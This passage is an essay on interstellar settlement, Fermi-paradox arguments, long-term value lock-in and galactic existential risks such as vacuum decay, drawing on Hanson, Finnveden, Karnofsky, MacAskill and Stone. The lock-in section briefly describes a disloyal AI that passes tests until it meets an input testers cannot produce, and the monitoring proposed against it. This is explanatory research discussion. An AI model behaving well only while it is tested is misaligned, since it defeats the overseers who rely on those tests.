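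Governments might also forbid expansion. The astronomer Frank Drake gives as one possible reason the fear that distant colonies, no longer under control, could attack the home system. Sagan and Newman argued that self-replicating probes would be so dangerous that nobody sensible would build them.

The energy required is a good objection to sending people. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues cite Stephen Ashworth's estimate that a ship of 10 million tonnes carrying 10,000 people at 5% of light speed would need 6.9 × 10²⁴ joules. That is about six years' energy for a society of 900 billion people spread through the solar system. The same energy would launch about 20 billion of the 380-gram probes described earlier, using a coilgun that wastes half its power. Anyone who could build self-copying probes could easily spare the energy to send a few.

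A civilisation could also have reasons to settle other systems. Ellery points out that a species could move its planet outwards as its star brightened, but would have to move to another star to survive once its own had shrunk to a white dwarf. For humanity that is billions of years away, so it is no reason to leave soon. Ellery also mentions watching for hostile neighbours, claiming resources before others do, and learning about the galaxy. A civilisation that valued good lives might also spread to create more of them.

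Supporters of expansion reply that a single launcher is enough, whatever most people want. According to Nautilus's *Galactic Settlement and the Fermi Paradox*, Hart doubted the assumption that all members of every alien species would avoid settling other stars for ever. Other writers call this assumption the "monocultural fallacy". If 1,000 societies each had a 1% chance of ever launching a self-copying probe, and decided independently, there would be a 99.996% chance that at least one would launch.

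Selection would strengthen the effect, because colonies that like to found colonies would soon outnumber the rest. Robert Bradbury proposed that advanced life comes to prefer hiding to spreading. Hanson (2003) replied that, without unified control over the universe, the preferences that last will be those whose holders leave the most descendants.

These replies are much weaker for a single early civilisation that controls all its launches. If one authority decides for everybody and has a 1% chance of choosing to launch, the chance of a launch is 1%, however many people live under it. Selection cannot explain the first launch either, since it can act only once there are several kinds of settlers that copy themselves. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), Hanson accepts that how our descendants treat the frontier will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era.

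Such an authority would have to prevent escapes. A coilgun millions of kilometres long would be hard to hide, but a rocket could leave without one. With the fission engine that Armstrong and Sandberg assume, a rocket of about 6 tonnes could accelerate a 500-kilogram replicator to 5% of light speed and stop it again. It would take 2,000 years to reach a star 100 light years away. The authority's probes, travelling at 10% of light speed, would take 1,000 years, so it would have up to 1,000 years to notice the escape and launch a probe that could overtake the rocket. But it would have to know where the rocket was going, and to enforce its ban on sending machines to other stars, it would have to send some itself.

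For a ban to have an even chance of lasting a billion years, the risk of a successful escape would also have to average less than about 7 in 10 billion per year. A civilisation with many independent groups would almost certainly fail to keep the risk that low, while a tightly unified one might manage it, but only if its rules and its means of enforcing them stayed fixed for that long. The same control would also let a unified civilisation expand under a single plan. Whether it spread would therefore depend on one decision, and we can't predict that decision just from knowing that the civilisation is unified.

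### A race that rewards speed

If many groups expand, competition could shape what they become. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) models colonies that grow at a star and then launch "seeds" towards further stars. Each colony chooses when to launch its seeds, how fast they fly and how tough they are. Nobody can enforce ownership of an unclaimed star, so it belongs to whoever arrives first. Hanson also assumes that colonies vary in what they want, and that the process lasts long enough for selection to determine which colonies are at the front.

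If a colony can launch *N* seeds and one in *A* survives the trip, the colony founds *G* = *N*/*A* new colonies on average. When *G* is greater than one, a rival in the same position could launch fewer seeds but send them earlier or faster. The rival's descendants would pull ahead and become the new front. This continues until *G* falls to one. At a stable front, each colony uses all its resources for launching seeds to found a single successor, and the lineage spreads at the highest average speed it can sustain.

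The dust estimates given earlier show how many more launches a long jump could need than a series of short hops. At half the speed of light, a lineage could cover 10,000 light years in ten hops with about 14 launches per hop, or 140 in all. With 500 years of building after each hop, this would take 25,000 years. A single jump would take 20,500 years, but would need about 400 billion launches for one arrival. A colony with no rivals would not make that many launches to save 4,500 years. At Hanson's front, however, a colony that could make the jump but chose not to would lose its place to one that did.

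Racers would also devote a lot of resources to protecting their seeds. If the danger is the same in every light year, a seed twice as tough faces half the risk per light year, and the number of launches needed for one arrival falls to the square root of what it was. A colony that would otherwise have to launch a trillion seeds could then launch a million, so it would be willing to use up to a million times as many resources on each.

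Colonists could waste resources at the stars they reach, as well as by launching seeds that never arrive. In Hanson's model, colonists who linger at a star fall behind, so few remain far behind the front, and those who do are in a hurry to catch up. They abandon stars with large amounts of material still unused because extracting it would take too long.

Reflective Disequilibrium (2012) poses the moral problem as a contest between two civilisations. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people leading rich, happy lives, while the Locusts only want to expand as fast as possible. If the Locusts have a large advantage, they will take almost all the star systems. But their advantage may be small, because the Eudaimonians could put just as much effort into expanding at the frontier and delay creating happy lives until they had secured the stars behind it. This would work only if they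 could hold those stars and still had the same goals when the expansion ended.

Sandberg (2018) questions in *Space races* whether a race would waste much. In his model, a group with more resources can beat a weaker rival to every destination by sending probes of the same mass at higher speed. If both sides can see this in advance, the weaker one has little reason to compete. Sandberg also assumes that nobody can profitably seize a star from its owners, because they could destroy its resources first.

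Making a probe faster also brings diminishing returns, because dust and radiation eventually make it useless to add more energy. Stopping to gather resources can even get settlers to a distant star sooner. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group holding 80% of a solar system's resources reaches a star 200 light years away in 240 years. A weaker group would need 361 years if it set out directly, but could arrive in 214 if it first used the resources of nearby systems to power a faster launch. The example assumes that both groups can turn matter entirely into energy, which nobody knows how to do. Sandberg concludes that powering the expansion would use up very little material compared with what the settlers gained.

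He allows for two exceptions. A group might launch enormous numbers of probes to get a few through heavy dust, or evenly matched rivals might reach the same top speed and launch extra probes for more chances to win. He also warns that groups lose the ability to coordinate over large distances, so bad rules set before departure could still lead to major waste.

The disagreement depends largely on how many generations of settlers there are. A lineage passes through about 8,000 colonies on its way to the far edge of the galaxy if each hop is 10 light years, but only about 80 if each hop is 1,000 light years. More generations give selection more chances to favour the fastest settlers. If one civilisation launched directly from home to every star, the galaxy would fill without any colony launching anything, and selection at the frontier would have almost no effect.

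## Whether values and institutions could stay fixed for billions of years

If settlement passes through thousands of colonies, the founders' plans have thousands of chances to change. The most ambitious version of the claim about a galaxy-wide civilisation therefore requires lock-in, meaning that the civilisation's values or rulers stay fixed while it spreads and for billions of years afterwards.

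Writers use "lock-in" for very different lengths of time. *Here Are The Pathways*, a post on how lock-in might come about, applies it to anything that stays stable for centuries or longer. A regime that lasted 1,000 years would qualify, but in that time a probe flying at 10% of light speed covers only 100 light years. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, define the term more carefully. A feature of society becomes locked in at a certain time if its long-run form was uncertain before then and far fewer outcomes remain likely afterwards. Those outcomes can include change, so a society could lock in democracy while its governments kept changing. The paper focuses mostly on values and on lock-in that lasts at least millions of years.

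### Why past societies changed

No state has kept its values and institutions fixed for anywhere near billions of years. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years before Germany lost the Second World War, and the Aztec empire lasted about a century before Spanish invaders and their local allies conquered it. Outsiders can also change a state without conquering it. Japan had almost given up guns until an American fleet arrived in 1853. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Finnveden and colleagues cite, argues that Soviet party members lost faith in communism partly because people in other countries were obviously richer and happier.

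Caplan thinks the deaths of leaders did even more to change communist ideology in the Soviet Union and China, but digital rulers would not have to die. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), the philosopher William MacAskill imagines that Stalin could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Karnofsky, in *Weak point in "most important century"*, adds that the rest of the population might also stop being replaced by new generations once a region held as many digital people as it could support.

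Ending ageing might do little by itself to keep rulers in power. An analysis by Sandberg, which Finnveden and colleagues mention, suggests that without ageing the average dictator would rule for only four more years. That makes sense if rulers face several dangers, because the others would remain. Even a regime with only one danger left, which had a one-in-a-million chance of ending it each year, would last only a million years on average.

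New technology has also changed what people value. Farming brought people together in larger groups and probably made them more willing to accept hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. Finnveden and colleagues expect such upheavals to end at technological maturity, when a civilisation has invented every major technology. The upheavals might end sooner if one group became so dominant that no invention could help a rival overtake it.

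Rebellion is the remaining cause of change. Many coups succeed because the army or police join in or stand aside. If AI systems that shared the rulers' goals did the work of soldiers, police and officials, the regime would not depend on anyone who might defect. MacAskill points out in the Forethought essay that rulers who could design new citizens might not even need to watch them, because they could design them to sincerely approve of the regime.

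Karnofsky's resettable virtual world would combine several of these controls. Whoever ran the server could see everything that happened inside. A program would regularly compare chosen features, such as who governs, with a stored record, and either restore any that had changed or reload the whole world from a backup. The inhabitants would then carry on, perhaps without remembering what they had changed. Karnofsky finds the possibility of lock-in scary by default, though he can imagine good uses, such as protecting human rights.

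Such a reset protects only what is inside the virtual world. The people or AIs who control the server could change their minds, and an enemy could destroy it. The program must also recognise forbidden changes. Checking the ruler's name is simple, but measuring a religion's influence takes judgement, and the program's standard of judgement would have to stay fixed as well.

### The argument of *AGI and Lock-in*

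Finnveden and colleagues argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it technically possible to build an institution that pursued almost any chosen values for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They define AGI as AI that can do every relevant task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. The institution would have to preserve information, carry out intentions and prevent disruption.

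To keep its values fixed, a digital civilisation would store them in great detail, if necessary as whole minds, with many copies in different places. It would have AI systems that shared those values carry out its intentions. It could test these systems in simulated crises, inspect their internal workings, and often reset them to a trusted state.

The institution would need overwhelming power from the start to prevent disruption. It could have that power if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up. It could then run far more loyal AI systems than there are humans, and use them to stop anyone from building weapons of mass destruction, founding a rival power or leaving for unclaimed stars.

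The most extreme form of surveillance would assign one AI to watch each person full-time. In 2022, renting chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour. At that price, watching eight billion people would cost $700 trillion a year, around seven times the world's economic output. If computing became 100 times cheaper, the cost would fall to about 7% of that output. The authors think a dominant institution would probably need much less surveillance than this.

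They don't claim that anyone will build such an institution. Perhaps hardly anyone would want one whose goals they could not later change, or perhaps most people would come to similar views about what is good if they thought for long enough. They also don't claim that it would be possible as soon as AGI existed. But they don't think extreme stability would necessarily take great effort, because values might settle by default once people stopped ageing and technology stopped changing.

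They consider their arguments about preserving information and preventing disruption solid, but they are less sure of their argument about carrying out intentions, because they cannot identify and rule out every source of drift. They are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, since an institution there could give up growth and new technology altogether. Over billions of years it would have to leave Earth, and it might meet aliens or physical events that nobody has foreseen. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years, and they regard a probability of at least 20% as fairly robust.

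Values and institutions are easiest to keep fixed in a society that stagnates, but a society that stagnates today will never build starships. A galaxy-wide civilisation would have to keep its values through a long period of invention before it could stop changing.

### How copies and votes protect data

Storing data for a billion years is the easiest part of the plan, but a single copy would not be enough. Suppose each bit in a computer's memory has a 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ chance per day of flipping from 0 to 1 or back, which is a plausible rate for ordinary memory. A billion years is 365 billion days, so each bit would flip between five and six times on average, which would reduce the copy to noise.

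A computer can keep three copies of the data, compare them once a day, and correct any bit that differs from the other two copies. A bit is then lost only if two of its three copies flip on the same day, which has a chance of about 3*p*². With five copies, three must flip on the same day, and the chance is about 10*p*³. The table applies this method to a petabyte of data, which is slightly less than the earlier estimate for a stored human mind.

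| Copies of each bit | Time between repairs | Chance that a given bit is wrong after a billion years | Wrong bits expected in a petabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No repairs | 50% | 4 × 10¹⁵, or half of them |
| 3 | One day | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2 million |
| 5 | One day | 1.2 × 10⁻²⁰ | 0.0001 |
| 5 | One year | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 13 |
| 7 | One year | 3.1 × 10⁻²³ | 0.00000025 |

With five copies and daily repairs, the chance of even one wrong bit in the petabyte is about 1 in 10,000. Repairing only once a year raises the expected number of errors to 13, but adding two copies brings it below the level for five copies repaired daily.

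The same reasoning applies to the loss of a whole building. Suppose an institution keeps its data at five sites, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being lost on any given day, and always replaces a lost site within a day. The chance of ever losing all five on the same day is about 0.04% over a billion years. Keeping five copies at each of the five sites would take 25 petabytes of storage for every petabyte protected. That is practical for a few important minds but would take a great deal of extra storage if applied to everything a civilisation knows.

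The computer that counts the votes can also make mistakes. Von Neumann showed in the 1950s how to compute reliably with unreliable parts, by doing each step several times on separate hardware and passing on the most common answer. According to Finnveden and colleagues, the extra hardware required grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so even enormous computations remain practical.

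These methods require a working civilisation to supply power and replace worn-out parts. Without maintenance, the storage material would decay, and voting among the copies could not recover the data. The calculations also assume that faults are independent. If an event that would destroy every copy at once had a one-in-a-billion chance of happening each year, the data would have a 63% chance of being lost within a billion years, however many copies there were. Keeping that chance below 1% would require such events to be rarer than about one in 100 billion years.

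### Keeping the words and losing the meaning

Later generations could have a perfect copy of a law and still not know how to apply it to something new. Finnveden and colleagues give the example of the Bible, which has been very influential for centuries although nobody can ask the people who wrote it what they would think of a new technology. Digital people would raise many such questions. For example, if a constitution gives each person one vote and someone makes 1,000 copies of herself the day before an election, it is unclear whether all the copies can vote.

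One proposal is to preserve people or AIs that can interpret an institution's values, along with the values themselves. The institution could store its founders as emulations, or train an AI on their views until it could predict their judgements about unusual cases. Whenever a difficult question arose, the institution would run an unchanged copy and ask it. In the Forethought essay, MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

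But the copy would first have to learn what had happened since its creation, and learning might change its values. Human values seem to be spread across habits, intuitions and ways of thinking, all of which change with new experience. If AI systems hold their values in the same way, an institution could not be certain that updating their knowledge had left their values unchanged. If it could keep their goals in a separate file, protecting that file would solve most of the problem. Riedel (2021), in *Value lock-in notes*, makes the whole conclusion conditional on AGI with stable goals, so anyone who doubts that such a system is possible can reject the argument.

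Finnveden and colleagues suggest several precautions against drift. The institution could wake many copies, explain the situation differently to each, and let them discuss it before deciding. It could reset AI workers after routine jobs. Longer jobs would need supervisors that knew fewer details and so were less exposed to whatever might have changed the workers' values.

Testing cannot cover every input an AI might receive. A disloyal AI could behave well until it received one that its testers were unable to produce, such as the prime factors of a very large number, which are extremely hard to find but easy to check. One proposed response is to supervise any system that meets such an unusual input and to look for disloyal plans in its internal computations. This would work only if people, or other AIs, could understand those computations well enough.

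If an argument still caused trouble, the institution could refuse to consider it and accept a safe but less than ideal decision. In the extreme, it could ban philosophy, or stop all technological and social change. The paper concludes that an institution could more likely than not remove almost all internal drift if it wanted to. That conclusion seems reasonable for an institution willing to stop thinking about difficult questions, but many people would not want their values preserved that way. The paper also accepts that careful moral thought might lead everyone to similar conclusions, in which case only institutions that avoided such thought could keep very different values.

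### Faults that every copy shares

Majority votes help much less with judgement than with memory. Suppose five AI judges each make the wrong decision in one case in 100, independently of one another. The majority will be wrong in about one case in 100,000. But if a flaw in their common design makes all of them wrong in one case in 1,000, the majority will be wrong at least that often, however many judges with the same design the institution adds.

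Identical copies are likely to share any weakness in the stored original, so an argument or a piece of hostile software that corrupts one copy will probably corrupt the rest. Giving each copy a different explanation of the case protects against mistakes caused by the wording, but not against a shared weakness.

An institution could use judges with several different designs so that a single fault is less likely to affect them all, just as some aircraft use different types of flight computer. However, these judges would also be more likely to interpret the founders' values differently, so the institution would have to accept some disagreement about its values.

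Finnveden and colleagues name cybersecurity as their main uncertainty when they discuss how much control a dominant institution would need. A single attack might cripple a centralised world but not a decentralised one. This looks like a more serious gap in the argument than random errors, because no test could show that a shared fault would occur less than once in 100 billion years.

### When a reply takes 200,000 years

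A signal takes up to 100,000 years to cross the galaxy, so a settlement on one side could wait 200,000 years for an answer from the other. Nobody could run a galaxy-wide government in the ordinary sense.

The communication delay doesn't affect stored data, because each settlement can keep its own copies and repair them daily. Finnveden and colleagues argue that values could also survive without communication. If every expedition left with the same stable values, each settlement would keep them on its own. Settlements might develop different ways of pursuing their goals, but if they met, they could settle these differences by a procedure agreed before departure. A civilisation that only wanted to survive could avoid most of the problem by staying in a few neighbouring systems.

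Complete uniformity would still be very hard to maintain. For an even chance that none of 250 billion settlements changed its values in a billion years, each settlement's annual risk of change would have to be below about 3 in 10²¹. Keeping the values of most settlements fixed would be far easier. At an annual risk of one in 100 billion, about 1% would change in a billion years. The outcome would depend on whether the changed settlements could spread.

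Loyal neighbours might be able to stop a settlement that rejected the founders' values, if they were close enough. A neighbour 10 light years away would notice after 10 years and could send a probe that arrived a century later, well within the 500 years that a new factory might need to build its first copies. If the nearest loyal settlement was 1,000 light years away, the response would take 11,000 years. By then, the rebels' descendants could have spread about 180 light years.

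Any force sent in response would also have to defeat the rebels when it arrived. If star systems are easy to defend, rebellious settlements are as safe from conquest as loyal ones. A civilisation would want attack to be easy if it relied on its settlements to correct one another, but hard if it feared outside enemies.

### Competition between societies

Karnofsky reports that Hanson, on Overcoming Bias, criticised Karnofsky's earlier account of lock-in because competition between societies would continue. A government with complete control at home could still be attacked from abroad, and there is no obvious reason why new technology would stop such attacks. In Hanson's model of a settlement race, described earlier, competition can also change what colonists want.

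Karnofsky agrees that technology is less likely to remove this cause of change than any of the others, but he gives three ways it might disappear. The first country to automate research could gain the equivalent of several centuries' lead and become the only power that mattered. Rival powers could divide the galaxy between them and agree never to cross the borders. Or settlements might be easier to defend than to attack.

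The Forethought essay develops the last two possibilities. Two countries could build their military AIs to obey a treaty and let each other inspect the systems, which would make cheating much harder. If star systems were easy to defend, whoever first claimed them could keep them for ever, and later trade would still depend on who had owned what at the start. MacAskill acknowledges that past defensive advantages, such as castles and trenches, were temporary. For this argument to work, defence would have to keep its advantage against every weapon ever invented, and nobody can yet judge whether it would.

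Karnofsky sorts possible long-run futures into three categories. In "full discretionary lock-in", governments fix in place whatever features of society they choose. In "predictable competitive dynamics", military rivalry fills most of the galaxy with the hardest-working and most aggressive beings, who may do little except compete for resources. In "true dynamism", important things keep changing in ways no one can predict, perhaps because people have deliberately prevented the other two outcomes.

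Competition might therefore stop any government from choosing the galaxy's values, but those values could still become fixed. Borders and rulers could change constantly while every successful society wanted much the same things. By Finnveden and colleagues' definition, that could count as a lock-in of values, even though nobody had chosen it. Hanson's objection is strong against a plan to preserve particular values, but weaker against the idea that the long-run future will become predictable.

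Karnofsky also argues that a society without lock-in keeps having chances to adopt it, but may never get out once it does. Finnveden and colleagues similarly argue that a society with some fixed chance each year of entering a stable state will eventually enter one. But stable states might also end. If a society had a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of entering lock-in and a 1 in a million chance per year of leaving it, it would spend 99% of its time locked in. Over a billion years, though, it would go through almost 1,000 separate periods of lock-in, possibly with different values each time.

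Karnofsky says he is far from confident about lock-in, but he thinks most of what matters in his case for the importance of this century would hold without it.

### Extending control a few years at a time

A government might reach billion-year stability in stages, using each period in power to secure a longer one. Forethought's essay calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Leaders who were safe for 10 years could use that time to secure another 20, then 40, and so on. They would not need the technology for permanent control at the start, as long as they had enough time to develop it.

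If each period were twice as long as the last, 27 of them would cover a billion years. The government would have a 76% chance of getting through all 27 if its chance of getting through each one were 99%, but only a 6% chance if it were 90%. Gradual improvement makes lock-in easier to begin, but the government would still need a very high chance of success at almost every stage.

MacAskill suggests that the founders of the United States may already have started such a process. Their liberal values have lasted for about 250 years in a changed but recognisable form, and could last far longer if the country came to lead a world in which AI systems enforced them. He compares history to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably until it settles in one slot. A roulette ball settles because of friction, so the strength of the comparison depends on the evidence that something similar will slow social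 change. His main candidates for that role are technological maturity and a single dominant power.

He estimates that the expected variance in the future's value (roughly, how much possible futures differ in how good they are) will fall by about a third this century. He attributes most of the fall to causes other than human extinction or AI seizing control. The figure is his personal judgement and does not come from a model.

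### A civilisation that outlives its values

A civilisation can last without keeping its original values. Life on Earth has survived for more than 3.5 billion years, although almost every species that ever lived is extinct. Similarly, new settlements could keep replacing failed ones even if each rejected the laws, religion and form of government of the settlement that founded it. The galaxy would stay inhabited, but people alive today would have little lasting influence over what its inhabitants cared about.

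Values can also outlast the state that promoted them, as Christianity outlasted the Roman Empire. In the Forethought essay, MacAskill treats the survival of values as much more important than that of a particular ruler or regime. He includes values that contain instructions for revising themselves, so a society could fix a commitment to open debate without fixing the conclusions of that debate. Such a society might preserve what its founders cared about most while everything else about it changed beyond recognition.

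Trying too hard to preserve values could shorten a civilisation's life. Finnveden and colleagues point out that an institution that stopped technological progress too early might never be able to leave the Earth. Its values might then stay fixed only until the brightening Sun made the planet uninhabitable, in one to two billion years.

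## Dangers that spread from star to star

A civilisation could survive even if it lost its founders' values. People who favour space settlement often describe it as insurance against extinction, since settlers from other worlds can rebuild one that a disaster destroys. A few settlements are enough to protect against local disasters, just as a few copies can protect stored data. Suppose that each settlement has an independent 10% chance of collapse per century, and that survivors elsewhere always resettle a lost world within the century. With nine settlements, the chance that all of them would collapse in the same century at some point in a billion years is about 1%. With twelve, the chance is about 1% over a trillion years.

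The calculation fails if a disaster can spread from star to star. *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (Stone, 2025) lists galactic existential risks, events that start in one place and could destroy a civilisation spread over many stars. Every new settlement is another place where such an event could begin. In reply, the philosopher Toby Ord gave a simple model of the trade-off, in which each planet has a 10% chance per century of destroying only itself, and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying every planet.

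| Settled planets | Chance per century that the whole civilisation ends |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 1% |
| 6 | 0.0007% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 million | 63% |

In this model, a civilisation is safest with six planets. Ord says he chose the inputs arbitrarily, but any risk that can spread between planets, however small, eventually outweighs the benefit of adding more planets as backups.

### What could travel between stars

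Stone leaves out local disasters such as asteroid impacts, nuclear wars and supernovae. For the rest, he guesses how likely it is that physics allows them and that they would end a galactic civilisation once started.

| Danger | Physics allows it | It would end the civilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Self-replicating machines | 100% | 75% |
| Superintelligent AI | 100% | 80% |
| Hostile aliens | 75% | 90% |
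| Vacuum decay | 50% | 100% |
| Strange matter | 20% | 80% |
| Runaway decay of particles, altered physical constants, contact with other universes | 10% each | 100% |
| Time travel | 10% | 50% |
| Social collapse or loss of value | 10% | 100% |

If these guesses were independent, the chance that at least one danger was real and fatal would be 99.6%. Without the first three rows, which depend on whether attackers can beat defenders, it would be 74%. In 2025 Stone thought that attackers would win. In *What to do in a vulnerable universe* (2026), he expected physics to favour defenders, and he put the probability that any galactic existential risk is real and fatal at between 20% and 70%, "depending on the day".

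The science-fiction writer Charlie Stross, whom Stone quotes, imagined a self-replicating probe that destroys any planet showing signs of technology. Lukas Finnveden, who co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*, replied that such probes might kill young civilisations but that an advanced one could spot and destroy them. He also argued that a distant attacker has to concentrate energy on a small target, which can dodge. A laser fired from 10 light years away would be aimed using information that was 20 years old by the time the beam arrived. A habitat that had changed its speed by one metre per second at the start of those 20 years would be about 630,000 kilometres from its expected position. However, a planet can't dodge, and a probe can correct its course as it approaches. The danger is greatest if hostile probes can multiply for a long time in systems that nobody is watching.

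Strange matter is a hypothetical material that contains a third kind of quark as well as the two found in ordinary atomic nuclei. If it were more stable than ordinary matter, a fragment might convert whatever it touched into more strange matter. A positively charged fragment would repel nuclei and stop growing, so runaway conversion probably requires a negative charge. Spreading from star to star would also require something to throw fragments that far, such as a collision between neutron stars. *A Resource Letter on Physical Eschatology* lists an official study of the risk that the Brookhaven heavy-ion collider could trigger this conversion or vacuum decay. Cosmic rays have caused comparable collisions for billions of years without converting the Earth or the Moon, which is good evidence that ordinary accelerators are safe.

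In his later essay, Stone adds the danger of ideas or messages so harmful that they could topple any society that received them. For digital people, hostile software is a more concrete version of this threat, because it could travel by radio and exploit a flaw that every copy shared. Settlements could protect themselves by refusing to run programs from elsewhere, but then they couldn't accept settlers who arrive as data.

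### Whether the vacuum is stable

Vacuum decay is the hardest of these dangers to defend against. The Higgs field, which gives particles their mass, is in a low-energy state throughout space, like a ball in a valley. If there is a deeper valley beyond a hill, the present state is a "false vacuum". A field can pass through the hill without enough energy to climb it, which Scientific American's *The Quantum Bubble That Could Destroy the Universe* compares to tunnelling.

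The change would begin in a tiny bubble. Turning a volume of space into the deeper state releases energy, while making the bubble's wall costs energy. In the simplest case, with a thin wall, a bubble of radius *r* has the energy

*E* = 4π*r*²σ − (4/3)π*r*³ε

where σ is the cost per unit of wall area and ε is the energy released per unit of volume. The total rises until *r* = 2σ/ε and falls after that. A smaller bubble shrinks away, while a larger one grows at almost the speed of light. Inside it, the laws of chemistry no longer hold. Observers outside would get almost no warning, because light from the wall would arrive only just before the wall itself.

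Whether the deeper valley exists depends largely on the mass of the top quark, the heaviest known particle. *Constraining the real singlet extension of the Standard Model* (2026) gives the mass as 172.4 GeV, give or take 0.7 GeV. (A GeV, or billion electronvolts, is roughly the energy in a proton's mass.) Current measurements favour a false vacuum, but they lie near the boundary and do not rule out a stable one. In *Top-Quark Physics after Evidence for Toponium*, Baer and Barger (2026) note that the answer depends on how physicists determine the mass, and that a future electron–positron collider could measure it to a few hundredths of a GeV.

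A precise mass would not settle the question, because the calculation applies today's theory at energies about a million times higher than any accelerator has reached. If the theory does hold there, an undisturbed vacuum should still have an expected lifetime of about 10¹³⁹ years, according to a 2018 calculation by Andreassen, Frost and Schwartz.

### Whether anyone could trigger its decay

Strumia (2023), in *Triggering Higgs vacuum decay*, calculates that reaching the deeper state takes a minimum of about 500 joules, which a 100-watt bulb uses in five seconds. But that energy has to form a smooth clump of at least 1,000 or so Higgs bosons in a region billions of times smaller than a proton. Collisions between a few particles almost never produce such a clump, however energetic they are. A very hot fireball doesn't help either, since heat raises the barrier between the two states.

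Strumia estimates that pairs of cosmic rays have probably collided at the relevant energies without harm. But 1,000 have never collided at once, so past collisions don't show whether that would be safe. He simulated one possible way to produce such a collision, in which beams of electrons converge on a point and build up the Higgs field until a bubble forms. His example takes about 20 million electrons and 160 million joules, or roughly 45 kilowatt-hours. Each electron would need several million times the energy of a proton in the Large Hadron Collider. At 100 million volts per metre, which the best conventional designs achieve, each accelerator would be about 500 million kilometres long, more than three times the distance from the Earth to the Sun. The simulation relies on favourable approximations, and no bubble formed when the beams were 10% weaker.

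The essay *Destroying the universe* estimates about a 90% chance that the vacuum is false and a 25% chance that an advanced civilisation could trigger its decay. About 10 percentage points of the 25% come from the Higgs field, partly through the disputed idea that tiny black holes could set off the decay. A further 16% chance comes from possible instabilities in quantum gravity, for which, according to the essay, it is hard even to describe a trigger.

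Specialists disagree widely. Stone, Saleh and colleagues (2025), in *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay*, wrote to 105 researchers and received 20 replies. On average, the respondents gave a 45.6% chance that the vacuum is false. Asked whether arbitrarily advanced technology could reliably trigger its decay if so, 11 answered 0% and five gave at least 90%. (The paper reports an average of 18.8% for this question, but the individual answers it describes would average at least 25%.)

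Some of those who answered 0% argued that natural events would already have triggered the decay. Strumia's result weakens that argument, because an engineered collision could differ from every natural one. Those who gave high answers assumed that sufficiently advanced technology can do anything the laws of physics allow. Finnveden's reply to Stone gives a counterexample: physics can describe a black hole of 10¹⁰⁰ kilograms, but the observable universe contains only about 10⁵³ kilograms of matter. The evidence suggests that triggered decay is a real possibility, but probably less likely than not.

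Somebody might also trigger vacuum decay deliberately. *Vacuum Decay*, a forum version of the survey, suggests that a civilisation might build the means to do so as a threat against rivals, or might do it to end suffering on an enormous scale. Stone considers the wish to end suffering the most likely motive for starting any galactic disaster.

### How small risks add up

Suppose that *N* star systems can each trigger a galactic disaster, and that each has a chance *p* of doing so in any century. Over *T* centuries, the expected number of triggers is *pNT*. If the triggers are independent, the chance of at least one is

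1 − exp(−*pNT*)

With 100 billion systems and a billion years, or 10 million centuries, *NT* is 10¹⁸. Keeping the total risk near 1% therefore requires *p*, the chance of a disaster per system per century, to be about 10⁻²⁰. Even if *p* were one in a trillion, the first disaster would come after about 1,000 years on average.

| Systems able to trigger a disaster | Period | Highest chance per system per century for a total risk of 1% |
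|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 1 billion years | 10⁻²⁰ |
| 100 billion | 1 million years | 10⁻¹⁷ |
| 1 million | 1 billion years | 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 1,000 | 1 billion years | 10⁻¹² |
| 1 | 1 billion years | 10⁻⁹ |

The last row shows that even a civilisation confined to one star system would have to keep its risk at one in a billion per century.

*N* may be smaller than the number of settled stars. Ord suggests that most settlements could be unable to cause a galactic disaster, for example because they contain only machines gathering energy, or their inhabitants live in virtual worlds and can't affect anything outside. He also doubts that population matters as much as the number of separately governed systems, since a well-run system can restrain its most reckless citizen. If 1,000 authorities governed the whole galaxy and each made a single decision about whether to allow dangerous experiments, the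 row for 1,000 systems would apply.

The risk might also fall with time. If *p* halved every century, the risk over all future time would be only twice the risk in the first century. In a galaxy of 100 billion systems, *p* could then start at about one in 20 trillion per system, 5 million times the limit for a constant risk. If *p* halved every million years, it could start no higher than about 7 × 10⁻¹⁸. The risk could equally rise as dangerous technology became cheaper.

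Finally, the formula applies only if the disaster is possible. If there is only a 25% chance that anyone can trigger vacuum decay, the risk from it can't exceed 25%, however many systems exist and however long they last. Stone's claim that a galactic disaster is practically certain depends on at least one such disaster being possible, and on the yearly risk not falling too quickly. Continued survival would be evidence that the disaster is impossible. In another reply, Michael St Jules compares this to tossing a coin that might have heads on both sides. Each time it lands heads, a two-headed coin becomes more likely. Suppose a civilisation starts with a 25% chance that decay is possible, and survives a period in which it would expect three triggers if it were. It should then lower that chance to about 1.6%.

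### Whether settlers could outrun a disaster

Some settlers might already be too far away for a disaster to reach them. Jelle Donders suggested to Stone that probes flying in opposite directions near the speed of light might escape each other's disasters. Dan Keys pointed out that such speeds do not simply add. Two probes leaving home in opposite directions at 70% of light speed separate at 94% of light speed, as measured from either one, so a bubble travelling at light speed could still cross from one to the other. In space that was not expanding, a bubble that started 1,000 light years behind a probe would catch it after about 10,000 years if the probe flew at 90% of light speed, and after about 1,100 years if it flew at 10%.

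The expansion of space can protect settlers in distant galaxies from dangers that spread from here. It carries those galaxies away so fast that even light leaving here today will never reach the ones now more than roughly 16 billion light years from us. It offers no protection within the Milky Way, because gravity holds the galaxy together.

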